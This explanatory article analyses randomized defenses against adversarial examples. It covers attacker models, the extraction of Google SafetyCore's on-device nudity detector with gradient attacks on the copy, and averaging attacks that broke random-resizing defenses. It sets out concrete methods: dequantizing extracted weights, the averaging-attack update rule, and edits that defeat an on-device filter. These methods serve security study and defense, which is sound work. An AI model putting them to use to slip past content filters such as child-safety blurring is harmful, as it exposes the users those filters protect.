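# Who controls the randomness when a randomized model runs on an attacker's own device

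## Randomized models, leaked weights and what an attacker can know about the random draw

A randomized model is a machine-learning model whose answer depends on both the input and random numbers that the program draws while it runs. The same photograph, submitted twice, may get two different labels. Researchers have proposed this randomness as a defense because an attacker who prepares a deceptive input in advance cannot know exactly which version of the model will process it.

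The argument assumes that the attacker cannot influence the random draw. But many models run on phones and other devices that the attacker may own. The owner may be able to copy the model off the device and then run the copy with any random numbers, or with none. Yet the same person may want to deceive someone else's phone or a company's server, where they have no access to the draw. So the value of randomization after a model leaks depends on who draws the random numbers, when they are drawn, and who can see or repeat the draw.

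### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition, in which a changed version x′ of a natural input x counts if the model gets x′ wrong and the distance between x and x′ stays within a small limit ε. For images, the distance is often the largest change to any single pixel. The limit is meant to keep the true answer the same, since a picture of a cat still shows a cat after every pixel is changed by one percent. In other domains, keeping the change small matters less. Someone hiding malware can alter the file heavily, as long as the program still does its damage.

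An attacker who has the model's weights usually uses gradients to find inputs that the model gets wrong. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would increase the model's error. The attacker shifts all the pixels a little in that direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.

Training a model on adversarial examples partly protects it against attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four image classifiers trained this way. The best, Swin-L, labelled 79.7% of 1,000 test photographs correctly, and 62.3% after a standard set of attacks had changed each pixel by at most 4 steps on a 255-step scale. The weakest, ResNet-101, fell from 71.0% to 42.2%.

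### Where the random numbers enter

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) sorts randomized defenses into two groups. Some add noise to the input, the weights, or the internal values that pass from layer to layer. Others keep several models and pick one at random for each input. A designer can also add noise to the output, so that the reported score is always slightly off.

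*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) presents a defense that adds noise to the input. It shifts every pixel by a random amount between −δ and +δ, then coarsens or smooths the image before classifying it. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) describes a network that applies noise internally, drawing new Gaussian noise on every run to perturb the output of each block of layers.

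With ten possible labels, Sharad and colleagues found that very strong noise pushed accuracy on untouched images down towards 10%, the level of guessing. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) also warns that excessive noise hurts accuracy. It proposes a similar-sounding scheme in which a graphics processor runs at too low a voltage during training and its errors supply the noise. That scheme falls outside the definition used here because the finished model runs deterministically, so there is no random draw for an attacker to predict.

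We can write the model as f(x; r), where x is the input and r is all the random numbers used in one run. The same x and r always give the same answer, so all of the unpredictability comes from r.

### Seeds and generators

Software usually gets r from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic algorithm that computes a long sequence of random-looking numbers from one starting value, the seed. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) explains that anyone who has the seed can compute the entire sequence. Where security depends on the numbers, the seed should therefore be secret, come from a range too large to search, and change often. If the generator is cryptographically secure, nobody without the seed can feasibly tell its output from true randomness.

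Machine-learning software does not reliably meet these conditions. Prabhu and colleagues reviewed the common frameworks and found that PyTorch normally takes its seed from the operating system's pool of physical noise but uses the clock on 32-bit Windows. JAX leaves the choice of seed to the user, and Keras defaults to the same fixed text for everyone.

A random seed taken from a clock can be guessed. In an example about privacy noise, Prabhu and colleagues consider an attacker who knows to within ten seconds when a server started. If the clock counts microseconds, that leaves ten million candidate seeds, or about 23 bits, and a computer can try them all offline. The same arithmetic would apply to a randomized defense seeded this way, so an attacker could learn r without access to the victim's machine.

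### Extracted weights and Kerckhoffs's principle

Extracted weights are model parameters that an attacker has copied from an app, a file or a device's memory. Before such a leak, the attacker works in what NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls a black-box setting, where they may be able to send queries and read answers but know little or nothing else about the model. They can also build a substitute model, make adversarial examples on it and hope that these transfer, meaning that they also succeed on the original model.

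An attacker who has the weights and a description of the defense can mount a white-box attack, computing gradients instead of estimating them from the model's answers. As Sharad and colleagues point out, the attacker can also emulate the classifier without querying it, so they can retry freely and nobody else sees the failed attempts. In the notation above, they can evaluate f(x; r) for any x and any r, but they can't learn from the leaked file which r another machine will draw later.

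Cryptographers have long separated these two kinds of knowledge. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second, in the English version given in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that the system must not depend on secrecy and "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". The modern form of this requirement, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a defense may rest on a secret key but not on a secret design. Petitcolas infers from this principle that every secret is a potential point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

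Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They say the defender must be able to replace any secret in a defense easily if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to work out the secret. Random numbers drawn afresh at every run meet both conditions, as long as the defense would still work if the attacker knew their distribution. A fixed random vector added to the model's output does not, because the attacker can subtract the expected output from the observed one to recover the vector. An attacker who has extracted the weights can do this subtraction exactly.

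The weights make a bad key by these standards because every device contains a copy, and replacing them means retraining the model and updating every device.

The second requirement, however, concerns only an attacker who sends queries from outside. Random numbers can be unpredictable to outsiders but visible to whoever owns the machine that draws them. Two positions therefore need separate names. An own-device attacker runs the model on hardware they control and wants a particular result there, such as their own phone failing to flag a photograph. A remote attacker prepares an input that a victim's device or a server will process using its own random draw. The same person, with the same extracted weights, can be in either position.

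### Four attackers

Let S(x, r) = 1 if input x fools the model under draw r, and 0 otherwise. The input x can be any input the attacker may use, such as any version of one photograph within the limit ε. E_r means the average over possible draws, weighted by how likely each is. Because S is always 0 or 1, its average is the probability that x fools the model.

The committed attacker must settle on x before the machine draws r. The best achievable success rate is

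max over x of E_r[S(x, r)].

A remote attacker with extracted weights is normally in this situation, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues assume it too. Their attacker has complete access to the classifier but "does not know and cannot manipulate the randomness". Such an attacker can look for a good x with an averaging attack, also called expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimizes one input over many simulated draws.

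The informed attacker sees r first and then picks x to suit it. This is a known-noise attack, and its value is

E_r[max over x of S(x, r)].

The informed attacker still has no control over r, and may run into a draw that no available input can beat.

The persistent attacker sends the same x again and again, and the machine draws anew each time. If x succeeds with probability p per draw, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

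1 − (1 − p)^N.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. At p = 1%, the attacker's chance of at least one success passes 50% on the 69th attempt. The attacker doesn't need the weights to keep trying, but does need to see the resulting labels and to work in a setting where failed attempts use few resources and carry little risk.

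Published success rates often leave out an attacker who can try repeatedly. In Sharad and colleagues' formal attack game, the attacker gets only one attempt per starting image, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues explicitly set repeated attempts aside in favor of average accuracy. A system can do well under such rules and still be broken within an hour by an attacker who keeps trying.

The choosing attacker sets r as well as x:

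max over x and r of S(x, r).

This value is either 0 or 1. The attacker needs only one pair of input and random draw that works, however unlikely that draw would be in honest use. An attacker who runs the model on their own device can usually force that draw by fixing the seed. Lucas and colleagues fixed the seed in their research, resetting it before every prediction to make randomized defenses deterministic.

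The committed attacker never does better than the informed attacker, who never does better than the choosing attacker. For any input x and draw r, S(x, r) is at most the best that any input achieves under r. Averaging over r preserves the inequality, so E_r[S(x, r)] is at most E_r[max over x of S(x, r)]. This holds for every x, including the committed attacker's best one, which proves the first comparison. The second holds because the informed attacker's value is an average of numbers that never exceed the overall maximum, which is the choosing attacker's value. The persistent attacker has no fixed place in this order. With N = 1 and the best x, they match the committed attacker, and if p is above zero, their chance of success approaches 1 as N grows.

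By keeping r hidden, the defender gains the difference between the committed and informed values. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call this difference the "matching penny gap", after the game in which one player tries to match the other's hidden coin. It is positive when different draws have different weaknesses and no single input exploits all of them. They prove that, under attack, a randomized model's error rate equals the average error rate of its component models minus the average gap. In one of their constructed examples, the best straight-line classifiers each have a failure rate of one third under attack, and choosing between two of them by a fair coin toss lowers it to a quarter.

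That advantage is over the individual components. The same work proves that for any randomized classifier in a two-class problem, some deterministic classifier does at least as well, although it may have to be more complex than any single component, such as a weighted vote among them. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) studies when randomization can help with more than two classes.

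### A worked example

Suppose a model has four equally likely draws and the attacker has two usable inputs, a and b. The entries are the values of S.

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The committed attacker chooses the input that works on the most draws. Input a works on one draw in four and b works on two, so they send b and succeed 50% of the time. The informed attacker knows which draw has come up, so they send a for draw 1 and b for draws 2 and 3. No input works on draw 4, so they succeed 75% of the time. The matching penny gap is the difference between these two rates, 25 percentage points.

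The persistent attacker sends b three times. Each attempt fails with probability one half, so all three fail with probability one eighth, and the attacker succeeds with probability 87.5%. This is higher than the informed attacker's success rate, even though the persistent attacker never learns anything about r. Draw 4 defeats the informed attacker's single attempt, but the persistent attacker can try again after an unfavourable draw.

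The choosing attacker sets the seed so that draw 2 comes up, submits b, and succeeds 100% of the time.

### Editing the program

An attacker who runs the model on their own device may not bother with any of this, because they can change the program that contains the model. Deleting the step that adds noise leaves a deterministic model, which is easier to attack with gradients. More directly, the attacker can overwrite the verdict so that the program reports "harmless" whatever the model computed.

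Rewriting the verdict is a stronger position than choosing r. If a model is so robust that S(x, r) = 0 for every input and every draw, the attacker who chooses r has a value of zero, but the attacker who rewrites the verdict still succeeds every time. NIST lists this capability separately as "source code control" and gives the random number generator as an example of what such an attacker might modify. Carlini and colleagues place tampering with the weights or the processing pipeline outside the scope of defenses against adversarial examples, which seems right, because someone who can write the answer doesn't need an input that produces it. But the edit affects only the machine on which the attacker makes it, so a remote attacker who rewrites their own copy doesn't change the victim's.

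### Fresh and per-device randomness

So far the machine has drawn a new r for each input (fresh randomness). For example, the defense of Sharad and colleagues picks a new random key for every image and expands it into noise for each pixel. A designer can instead draw r once for each device or copy and keep it (per-device randomness).

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) relies on a secret of this kind, a fixed string of bits kept inside a detector of adversarial examples. The attacker in its evaluation is a committed attacker who knows the whole design except the bits, treats them as a random variable, and optimizes against a guessed distribution. An attacker who could read the bits from the target's memory would be an informed attacker.

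Repeated attempts help an attacker less when each device keeps its draw than when draws are fresh. In the table's example, sending b three times to a device that keeps its draw succeeds with probability 50%, the same as sending it once, because a device with draw 1 or draw 4 resists b every time. Sending b and then a raises the probability to 75%, which is the informed attacker's value. Further attempts don't raise it, because a device with draw 4 never falls, whereas under fresh randomness every device eventually does. However, an attacker who learns a kept draw can use it until someone replaces it. Under fresh randomness, a past draw is useless unless it reveals the seed.

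Owning one device does not reveal the draw in another. If an attacker's own phone holds draw 1, *a* always works on that phone but succeeds only one time in four on a stranger's. They would do better to ignore their own draw and send *b*. This assumes that the draws differ between phones. If a manufacturer leaves the same default seed in every copy, an attacker who reads *r* on their own phone knows it for all the others.

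In theory, a defender can keep the same random draws without giving much help to an attacker who knows them. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, draw t sets of random numbers in advance, keep them, and take a majority vote of the resulting t models. If every allowed version of an image fools the model on clearly fewer than half of all possible draws, any one version is unlikely to fool it on a majority of the kept draws. With enough draws, that probability is small even when summed over all the versions an attacker could try. An attacker who knows every kept draw will then most likely find no version that works. The example in the table above does not meet the condition, since b fools the model on exactly half of the draws.

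The theorem sets the number of draws, t, at 100/η² times the logarithm of N/δ, where η is the margin below one half, N is the number of allowed versions and δ is a small failure probability. For a 32 × 32 color image with the usual limit of 8 steps per pixel value and a margin of 0.1, that comes to more than 80 million models. Ahmadi and colleagues used 11 in their experiment, and the theorem does not cover a vote that small. The 11 models kept 67.0% accuracy under a standard set of attacks, compared with 65.9% for a vote over 30 fresh draws. However, they had trained with the same random numbers they would later use, so the 1.1-point advantage may come from the training.

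## Google's SafetyCore image detector, extracted from an Android phone

SafetyCore, which Google introduced in November 2024, is an Android system service that checks pictures for nudity on the phone itself. A year later, in *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) described how they copied its model off a phone and used the copy to make pictures that the original misclassified. They describe no random step in the model, so the case shows how useful extracted weights are to an attacker who doesn't have to guess a random draw.

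### What the service does

According to Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*, the service runs on Android 9 and later and classifies content only when an app requests it. It does this on the phone and sends neither the images nor the results to Google. Google Messages, for example, uses it to blur images and videos that may contain nudity and to show a warning when someone receives, sends or forwards them. Users can dismiss the warning and continue.

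The warnings are off by default for adults and on for teenagers, who can turn them off in their account settings. Children with supervised accounts can't turn them off, but their parents can. Google concedes that the detector sometimes misses nudity and sometimes flags pictures that contain none.

### From a file on the phone to a working copy

Guyomard and colleagues searched the files that SafetyCore had downloaded to a Pixel 6 running Android 15 and found the model in one of them, unencrypted. It was in the TensorFlow Lite format, which is made for running models on phones and doesn't support the gradient calculations an attacker wants. The weights were also stored as 8-bit integers to save memory and computing time.

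Rounding the weights in this way, known as quantization, gives little protection. The converter turns each original weight w into an integer

w_q = round(w/s + z),

limited to the range that eight bits can hold. The scale s and the offset z are in the file too, so anyone can run the formula backwards:

w ≈ s · (w_q − z).

With a scale s = 0.02 and a zero point z = 0, for example, a weight of 0.137 becomes the integer 7, which converts back to 0.14. Guyomard and colleagues used the published tool REOM to convert the whole model back from integers and rebuild it in PyTorch, a framework that can compute gradients. They saw no significant difference between the rebuilt model and the quantized one.

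The researchers still had to work out what the model's inputs and outputs meant. The model took a color image of 224 × 224 pixels and returned four scores between 0 and 1. Explicit test pictures pushed some of the scores above 0.5, while harmless ones left all four below. The researchers used these results and the type of the final layer to infer how the model's error had probably been defined in training, and therefore what to increase in an attack.

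### What the altered pictures did

The researchers applied the standard gradient attack to three harmless pictures until the extracted model classified them as explicit. They then sent the pictures to an Android phone through Google Messages, and the app blurred all three.

The phone that blurred the pictures ran the unmodified service. The researchers altered only the pictures and their own copy of the model, so they demonstrated a remote attack, although they also had their own phone to extract the model from.

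Three pictures show that an attack prepared on the copy can carry over to the real app, but not how often it does, and the study reports no success rate. For ethical reasons, Guyomard and colleagues left out the more worrying case, an explicit picture that the phone fails to blur. They say the method is the same. That is probably right, but a missed detection may be harder to cause than a false alarm. If the app blurs a picture whenever any of the four scores passes 0.5, an attacker needs to raise only one score to cause a false alarm, but must keep all four down to cause a missed detection. The evidence therefore doesn't establish the study's claim that an attacker can fully bypass the filter for any picture.

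Results on other apps make the claim more plausible. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on models that run on users' devices, reports that the original REOM experiments converted 92.6% of 244 TensorFlow Lite models. Attacks that used the recovered gradients succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for attacks without them.

### How often extraction works

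Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) report the largest count in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of review in computer security). They collected about 210,000 Android app packages and found 16,500 models, of which about 3,000 were distinct. A tool that looks for unprotected model files could extract 48.81% of all the models but only 33.83% of the distinct ones, which implies that models shared by many apps are protected less often than the rest.

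Encrypted models are harder to get, but an app has to decrypt its model to run it, and an attacker can then try to copy it from memory. Nayan and colleagues tried this on ten encrypted models and recovered no complete, usable copy. Often the obstacle was an access requirement. Some apps required a phone number from a particular country, and banking apps required a local account before they would run the model.

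Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, had more success with 403 apps from Google Play. They extracted all 1,345 unencrypted models in these apps and 19 of the 21 encrypted ones. An earlier method recovered only 7 of the 21. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite another tool, DeMistify, which reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.7%).

These percentages measure different things. Nayan and colleagues counted protected models among their failures, whereas the THEMIS sample consisted of apps in which a search had already found recognizable model files, so it may miss apps whose developers hid their models well. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in another *SoK* review, conclude that extraction is still "far from trivial" where developers use their own encryption or unusual software frameworks. Even so, a designer who puts a model on millions of phones should assume that someone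 will extract it, because if every phone has the same file, one successful extraction is enough.

### Switching off detection on one's own phone

Most people can stop their own phone from flagging pictures without attacking the model. The main exception is a child with a supervised account. Adults can leave the warnings off, and Fox News' *'CyberGuy: How to factory reset your Android'* gives steps for uninstalling or disabling SafetyCore from the settings menu, tested on a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra.

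Google may soon extend the check. In *More Android apps could soon save you from sending accidental nudes*, Siddiqui and AssembleDebug (2026) found code in a test version of Android that links SafetyCore to the Photo Picker, the system menu many apps use to let users choose pictures. Apps might then stop minors from sending nude images. Siddiqui and AssembleDebug also note that users could easily avoid the check by sending the picture as a file instead of through the Photo Picker.

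Suppose the detector had no off switch and Google added random noise to it. The program would read the picture, draw random numbers r, compute the four scores and blur the picture if a score was too high. An owner with full control of the phone could interfere at any of these steps.

| What the owner changes | What the owner still needs | What the noise does afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the seed | A picture that beats one known draw | Repeats the same draw every time |
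| Deletes the noise | A picture that beats the plain model | Nothing |
| Feeds the model a harmless picture in place of the real one | Nothing | Very little, since harmless pictures normally pass |
| Replaces the model with one that always answers "harmless" | Nothing | Nothing |
| Overwrites the verdict | Nothing | Nothing |

Only the first two edits still require an adversarial example. Overwriting the verdict doesn't require the weights, so it would work even on an encrypted model that nobody had extracted. Even if the program took its random numbers from a perfect physical source, the phone's owner would still control the line of code that decides whether to blur.

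Researchers have made edits of this kind to many ordinary apps. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that inserted code into the step that prepares images for the model and succeeded on 81.56% of 320 apps. The THEMIS tool of Huang and colleagues marks models so that their owners can recognize stolen copies. To do so, it has to rewrite the model and rebuild the app around it, which worked for 327 of the 403 apps. Some of the failures came from checks that detect a rebuilt app. Such checks also run on the user's device, and the 2026 review by Huang and colleagues warns that an attacker can reverse engineer or tamper with them.

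SafetyCore is a system service, so these success rates may not carry over to it. Changing it would probably require more control of the phone than rebuilding an ordinary app, and a supervised child may not have that control. In that case the phone's restrictions on its user protect the filter, and they would protect it equally well without any noise.

Noise could matter on an owner's device if someone else relied on the verdict and could check how the phone produced it, for instance through hardware the owner can't alter. Nobody else relies on SafetyCore's verdicts in this way, since it reports them only to the app that asked for them.

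### Sending a picture that someone else's phone fails to flag

When someone sends a picture, the recipient's own copy of SafetyCore examines it. Guyomard and colleagues didn't test the detector with randomization, so what follows is inference from how their attack worked.

They could test their attack on an exact copy of the target model because, as they note, all Android devices share the same one. The model is also deterministic, so a picture that fools the attacker's copy should fool every phone with the same version, provided it arrives intact. The attacker can therefore test pictures first and send only one that is known to work. Without a random draw, the committed, informed and choosing attackers of the previous section are all in the same position.

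If the recipient's phone drew fresh random numbers for each picture, an attacker testing a picture in advance could learn only the probability, p, that the phone would fail to flag it. The attacker could estimate p by running the extracted model under thousands of simulated draws, and use an averaging attack to push p as high as possible. The noise would provide almost no protection if the attacker reached 99%, but would be quite useful if they couldn't get past 20%. The SafetyCore study doesn't show which is more likely, because that depends on the type of noise and on how the designers trained the model to cope with it.

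The number of recipients matters too. Suppose the attacker sends one picture to 1,000 phones. Today, a picture that gets past the attacker's own copy would get past roughly all of them. If each phone drew its randomness independently and p = 60%, about 400 would flag it. This is weak protection for a single recipient, but it prevents a picture that gets past one phone from getting past all of them.

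The attacker could also send the same picture several times. With p = 20%, the chance that at least one of three copies gets through is 49%. But each failure leaves the recipient with a blurred picture, a warning, and a button to block the sender's number. The sender doesn't see the detector's result, so they can't stop after the first success. This makes repetition riskier than it would be against a system that silently returns labels.

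A careless design could lose these advantages. If Messages reclassified a picture each time the recipient reopened the conversation, each new random draw would give the picture another chance to appear unblurred. The app should therefore store its first classification. The random numbers must also originate on the recipient's phone rather than come from a fixed seed in the model file.

Google could also update the model regularly. Guyomard and colleagues note that adversarial examples may stop working on a new version, but an attacker can extract the new one too. Noise doesn't have that weakness, but it would sometimes make the model misclassify ordinary pictures that score close to 0.5, adding to the mistakes Google already acknowledges.

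Little published work tests this idea on phones. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed attack papers, about a third of which covered adversarial attacks, but found no papers on defending against them. Their search covered only models running on users' devices, so it left out most research on randomized defenses.

### Can the attacker deliver the picture?

Huang and colleagues object in a 2026 review that adversarial attacks on deployed phone apps are hard to carry out. The attacker has to alter the input or rebuild the app with malicious code, and they call both "impracticable and detectable" once the app is on users' devices. Their main reason is that users normally control what goes into the model, by pointing the camera or choosing the file.

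The objection doesn't apply to someone attacking their own phone. The attacker is also the user, so they control the input, and no one else is there to detect a modified app. The review itself treats attacks from an installation the attacker controls as the practical ones.

For attacks on another person's phone, the objection's strength depends on where the app gets its inputs. It is strong for an app that looks for skin cancer, because the patient takes the photograph and a stranger has no obvious way to alter it. It is much weaker for a message filter, which examines what other people send. The attacker needs only the recipient's phone number, and Guyomard and colleagues sent their three pictures as ordinary messages.

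Other filters share this exposure. Meta (2026) has announced Scam Alert, an optional WhatsApp feature in which a model on the user's phone checks for likely scam messages. Scammers write the model's input, but gradient attacks would be harder because a word can't change by one percent as a pixel can. By contrast, the possible Photo Picker check would examine pictures that the phone's own user has chosen, so an outsider would again have trouble supplying the input.

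Even against a message filter, the attack works only if the recipient's phone has a version of the model that the picture still fools and the changes to the pixels survive transmission. Guyomard and colleagues saved their pictures in an uncompressed format because JPEG compression would have removed part of the alteration. A messaging service that compressed every picture would therefore make the attack harder, at least until the attacker worked out the compression settings and prepared the picture to withstand them.

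## Random resizing and added noise: the attacker has the weights but not the victim's draw

In the SafetyCore example, noise on the recipient's phone would help only if the attacker couldn't find a picture that works under most draws. Researchers tested this on ordinary image classifiers, mainly between 2017 and 2022. In the most informative tests, the attacker had the same knowledge as a remote attacker with extracted weights. The first defenses looked strong but lost most of their protection when researchers attacked them properly.

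### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, put two random steps in front of an existing image classifier. The first resizes a 299 × 299 image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels. The second places the result at a random position on a 331 × 331 canvas and fills the border with zeros. An image with sides of s pixels fits on the canvas in (332 − s)² positions, so the number of possible patterns is

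sum of (332 − s)² for s = 299 to 330 = 12,528.

The defense needs no retraining and reduces accuracy only slightly. With the random steps added, four networks still correctly labelled between 97.3% and 99.3% of 5,000 test images that all four had labelled correctly without them. Xie and colleagues also entered a competition at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference, combining the random steps with a network trained on adversarial examples. Their entry came second of 107, while the same network without the random steps came 56th.

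The paper tests the defense in three scenarios. In the "vanilla" attack, the attacker doesn't know about the random steps and prepares images on the original network. In the "single-pattern" attack, the attacker knows about them and prepares images for one fixed pattern, with the picture in the center of the canvas. In the "ensemble-pattern" attack, the attacker tries to fool the network under 21 fixed patterns at once, made from five sizes and up to five positions.

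The table gives the remaining accuracy of one of the networks, Inception-v3. The iterative attack is the Carlini–Wagner attack, which refines an image over many gradient steps. The one-step attack changes every pixel once, by up to 10 on the 0–255 scale.

| Scenario | Iterative attack, attacker's copy | Iterative attack, fresh draws | One-step attack, attacker's copy | One-step attack, fresh draws |
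|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0% | 96.9% | 33.0% | 52.4% |
| Single-pattern | 1.1% | 97.4% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| Ensemble-pattern | 0.6% | 62.9% | 30.4% | 32.8% |

The "attacker's copy" columns show what an attacker can do on their own device by fixing the random draw or deleting the random steps. The iterative attack leaves almost no accuracy. Since the defense involves no retraining, deleting the two steps restores the original network.

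The defense seemed to work against the remote attacker, whose results are in the "fresh draws" columns. Preparing images for 21 patterns instead of one made the iterative attack much stronger, which suggests that more patterns would have strengthened it further. Xie and colleagues agreed that the strongest attacker would consider all 12,528 patterns, but called this "computationally impossible" and said the attack might never converge.

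Two of their own results should have raised doubts. First, the one-step attack did better against fresh draws than the iterative one. An iterative attack can do everything a one-step attack can, so when it does worse, it has usually got stuck. The two attacks had different limits on pixel changes, so this result suggests a problem but doesn't prove there was one.

The second comes from a smaller experiment in which a 330-pixel image could take only four positions on the canvas. The attacker prepared images for three of the positions, and Xie and colleagues tested them on the fourth. Inception-v3 still labelled 70.2% of the images correctly under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 97.2% under DeepFool, another iterative attack. They took this as evidence that shifting an image by a single pixel is an effective defense. An attacker could easily have included all four positions, so the protection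 can't have come from the number of positions. It came from the attacks producing images that fitted particular positions too closely.

### The averaging attack

An averaging attack avoids this problem by drawing new patterns at every step. It works as follows:

1. Draw m sets of random numbers, r₁ to r_m, in the same way as the defense does.
2. Run the extracted model on the current image under each draw, and compute the gradient each time.
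3. Average the m gradients.
4. Move every pixel a small distance α in the direction given by the average, and pull back any pixel that has moved further than the limit ε.
5. Repeat with new draws until the image fools the model under draws it wasn't prepared for.

In symbols, with L for the model's error and y for the correct label, each update is

x ← x + α · sign( (1/m) · Σ ∇L(f(x; r_j), y) ),

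followed by the correction for ε. The method works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. The attacker wants to raise the error averaged over all possible draws, and a sample of draws gives an estimate of the direction that does so.

Suppose the gradients for one pixel under three draws are +4, −1 and +3. An attacker who used only the second draw would darken the pixel. An attacker who averages all three gets +2 and brightens it, which is right for two of the three draws and for the three together.

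Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used this attack on the defense of Xie and colleagues. They assumed that the attacker has the weights and knows the distribution of the random numbers, but not their values. They also set a harder task than Xie and colleagues had: the model had to give a particular wrong label, chosen at random, and no pixel could change by more than about 8 steps out of 255. An image counted as a success only if it fooled the model all ten times it was tested.

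The attack succeeded every time. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, compared with the 32.8% that remained under the strongest attack Xie and colleagues had tried.

The ten-out-of-ten rule makes this result much stronger evidence against the defense. An image that works on 90% of draws passes the test only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so nearly all of the images must have worked on almost every draw. An attacker who knew the draw in advance could hardly have done better, so the matching penny gap, which measures what the defender gains by hiding the draw, was close to zero.

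Athalye and colleagues broke other randomized defenses in the same study. Guo and colleagues had designed one that cropped and rescaled images or rebuilt them from random pieces, and had called the attacker's lack of access to the randomness "particularly crucial". The attack succeeded on every image against this defense too. Another defense randomly switched off some of the network's internal values, and averaging ten draws per step was enough to bring its accuracy to zero. According to Lucas and colleagues, later researchers built the random resizing and padding into their own attacks.

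### Why thousands of patterns gave so little protection

The attacker needs an image that works on most patterns, and a modest sample of patterns is enough to find one. They don't need to find the victim's pattern, so a large number of patterns doesn't force them to try every one, as a long password would.

An attacker who tests a finished image on 1,000 simulated draws learns its success rate to within about three percentage points, whether the defense has 12,528 patterns or 12 billion. The margin of error depends on the number of draws tested and on how much the results vary. For the same reason, a poll of 1,000 people has about the same margin of error in a city as in a large country.

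The patterns in this defense also differ very little. A classifier learns to recognize a cat anywhere in the picture and at many sizes, so it responds similarly when the cat is slightly shifted or enlarged. The small loss of accuracy on ordinary images confirms this. When a model responds almost identically to the patterns, they tend to share weaknesses, and an attacker can adjust a change that fools the model under one pattern to fool it under the others.

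*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker needs only a small fraction of the patterns. The earlier averaging attack on the defense of Xie and colleagues used 1,000 steps with 30 draws each, or 30,000 gradient computations. Gao and colleagues used 200 steps with one new draw each and still succeeded on every image. Their attack used at most 200 of the 12,528 patterns, less than 2%. Using every pattern at each step would have taken about 2.5 million gradient computations.

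A single draw per step was enough because an iterative attack already averages across its steps. If each step is small, the errors from one unusual draw largely cancel out over the following steps. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment on four other defenses that researchers had previously broken by averaging. With one draw per step, the attack succeeded between 96.1% and 100% of the time, though it needed 40,000 steps against one defense.

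Averaging over several draws within each step does help when the noise is strong. Gao and colleagues tested a classifier that adds heavy Gaussian noise to its input, with the attacker aiming for a particular wrong label. Using 1,000 gradient computations in both cases, 100 steps of ten draws each succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one draw. The hidden draw still gave some protection in that test, at least against attacks of that length.

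How many draws are enough depends on the defense. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) found no significant gain from averaging more than ten draws. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes another randomized defense, found that going from ten draws to twenty lowered that defense's accuracy by another 6.34 percentage points when pixels could change by up to 8 steps. A defense tested with only five or ten draws may therefore be weaker than its published accuracy suggests. Testers should keep adding draws until the accuracy stops falling.

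### Stronger randomness and its price

After the averaging attack, some designers tried far more randomness. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes one such defense, BaRT ("barrage of random transforms"), as a response to that attack. BaRT applies a random selection of 25 kinds of image transformation, in random order and with random settings. It held up for about three years. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) then found that the original test had been too optimistic. Some of the transformations have no usable gradient, and the testers had substituted a poor approximation. An attack with exact gradients did better on a version of BaRT limited to transformations with usable gradients.

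Gao and colleagues argue that random changes to the input have a more basic problem. Changes strong enough to disrupt an attack also make the model less accurate on ordinary images. The designer then trains the model on randomly changed images to restore its accuracy. But as the model learns to ignore the random changes, they also stop disrupting the attack.

They illustrate this with a problem in which each input is a single number. The inputs are normally distributed with variance 1, around +1 in one class and −1 in the other. The classifier uses only the input's sign, and the attacker can shift an input by up to ε. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and variance σ² to the input. They consider three versions of the defended classifier. The first keeps its old boundary at zero, the second is retrained to move its boundary to 1, and the third is retrained and then takes a majority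 vote over many draws.

Their formulas give the following results for ε = 0.5 and σ = 1.

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, old boundary | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

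The defended classifier gets fewer answers right under attack than the undefended one (third column), even though the noise helps by the measure of robustness that Gao and colleagues use (last column). The share that survives rises only because the noise has already made the classifier fail on many of the inputs that the attacker could have fooled. With a majority vote, the classifier's results are the same as without the defense.

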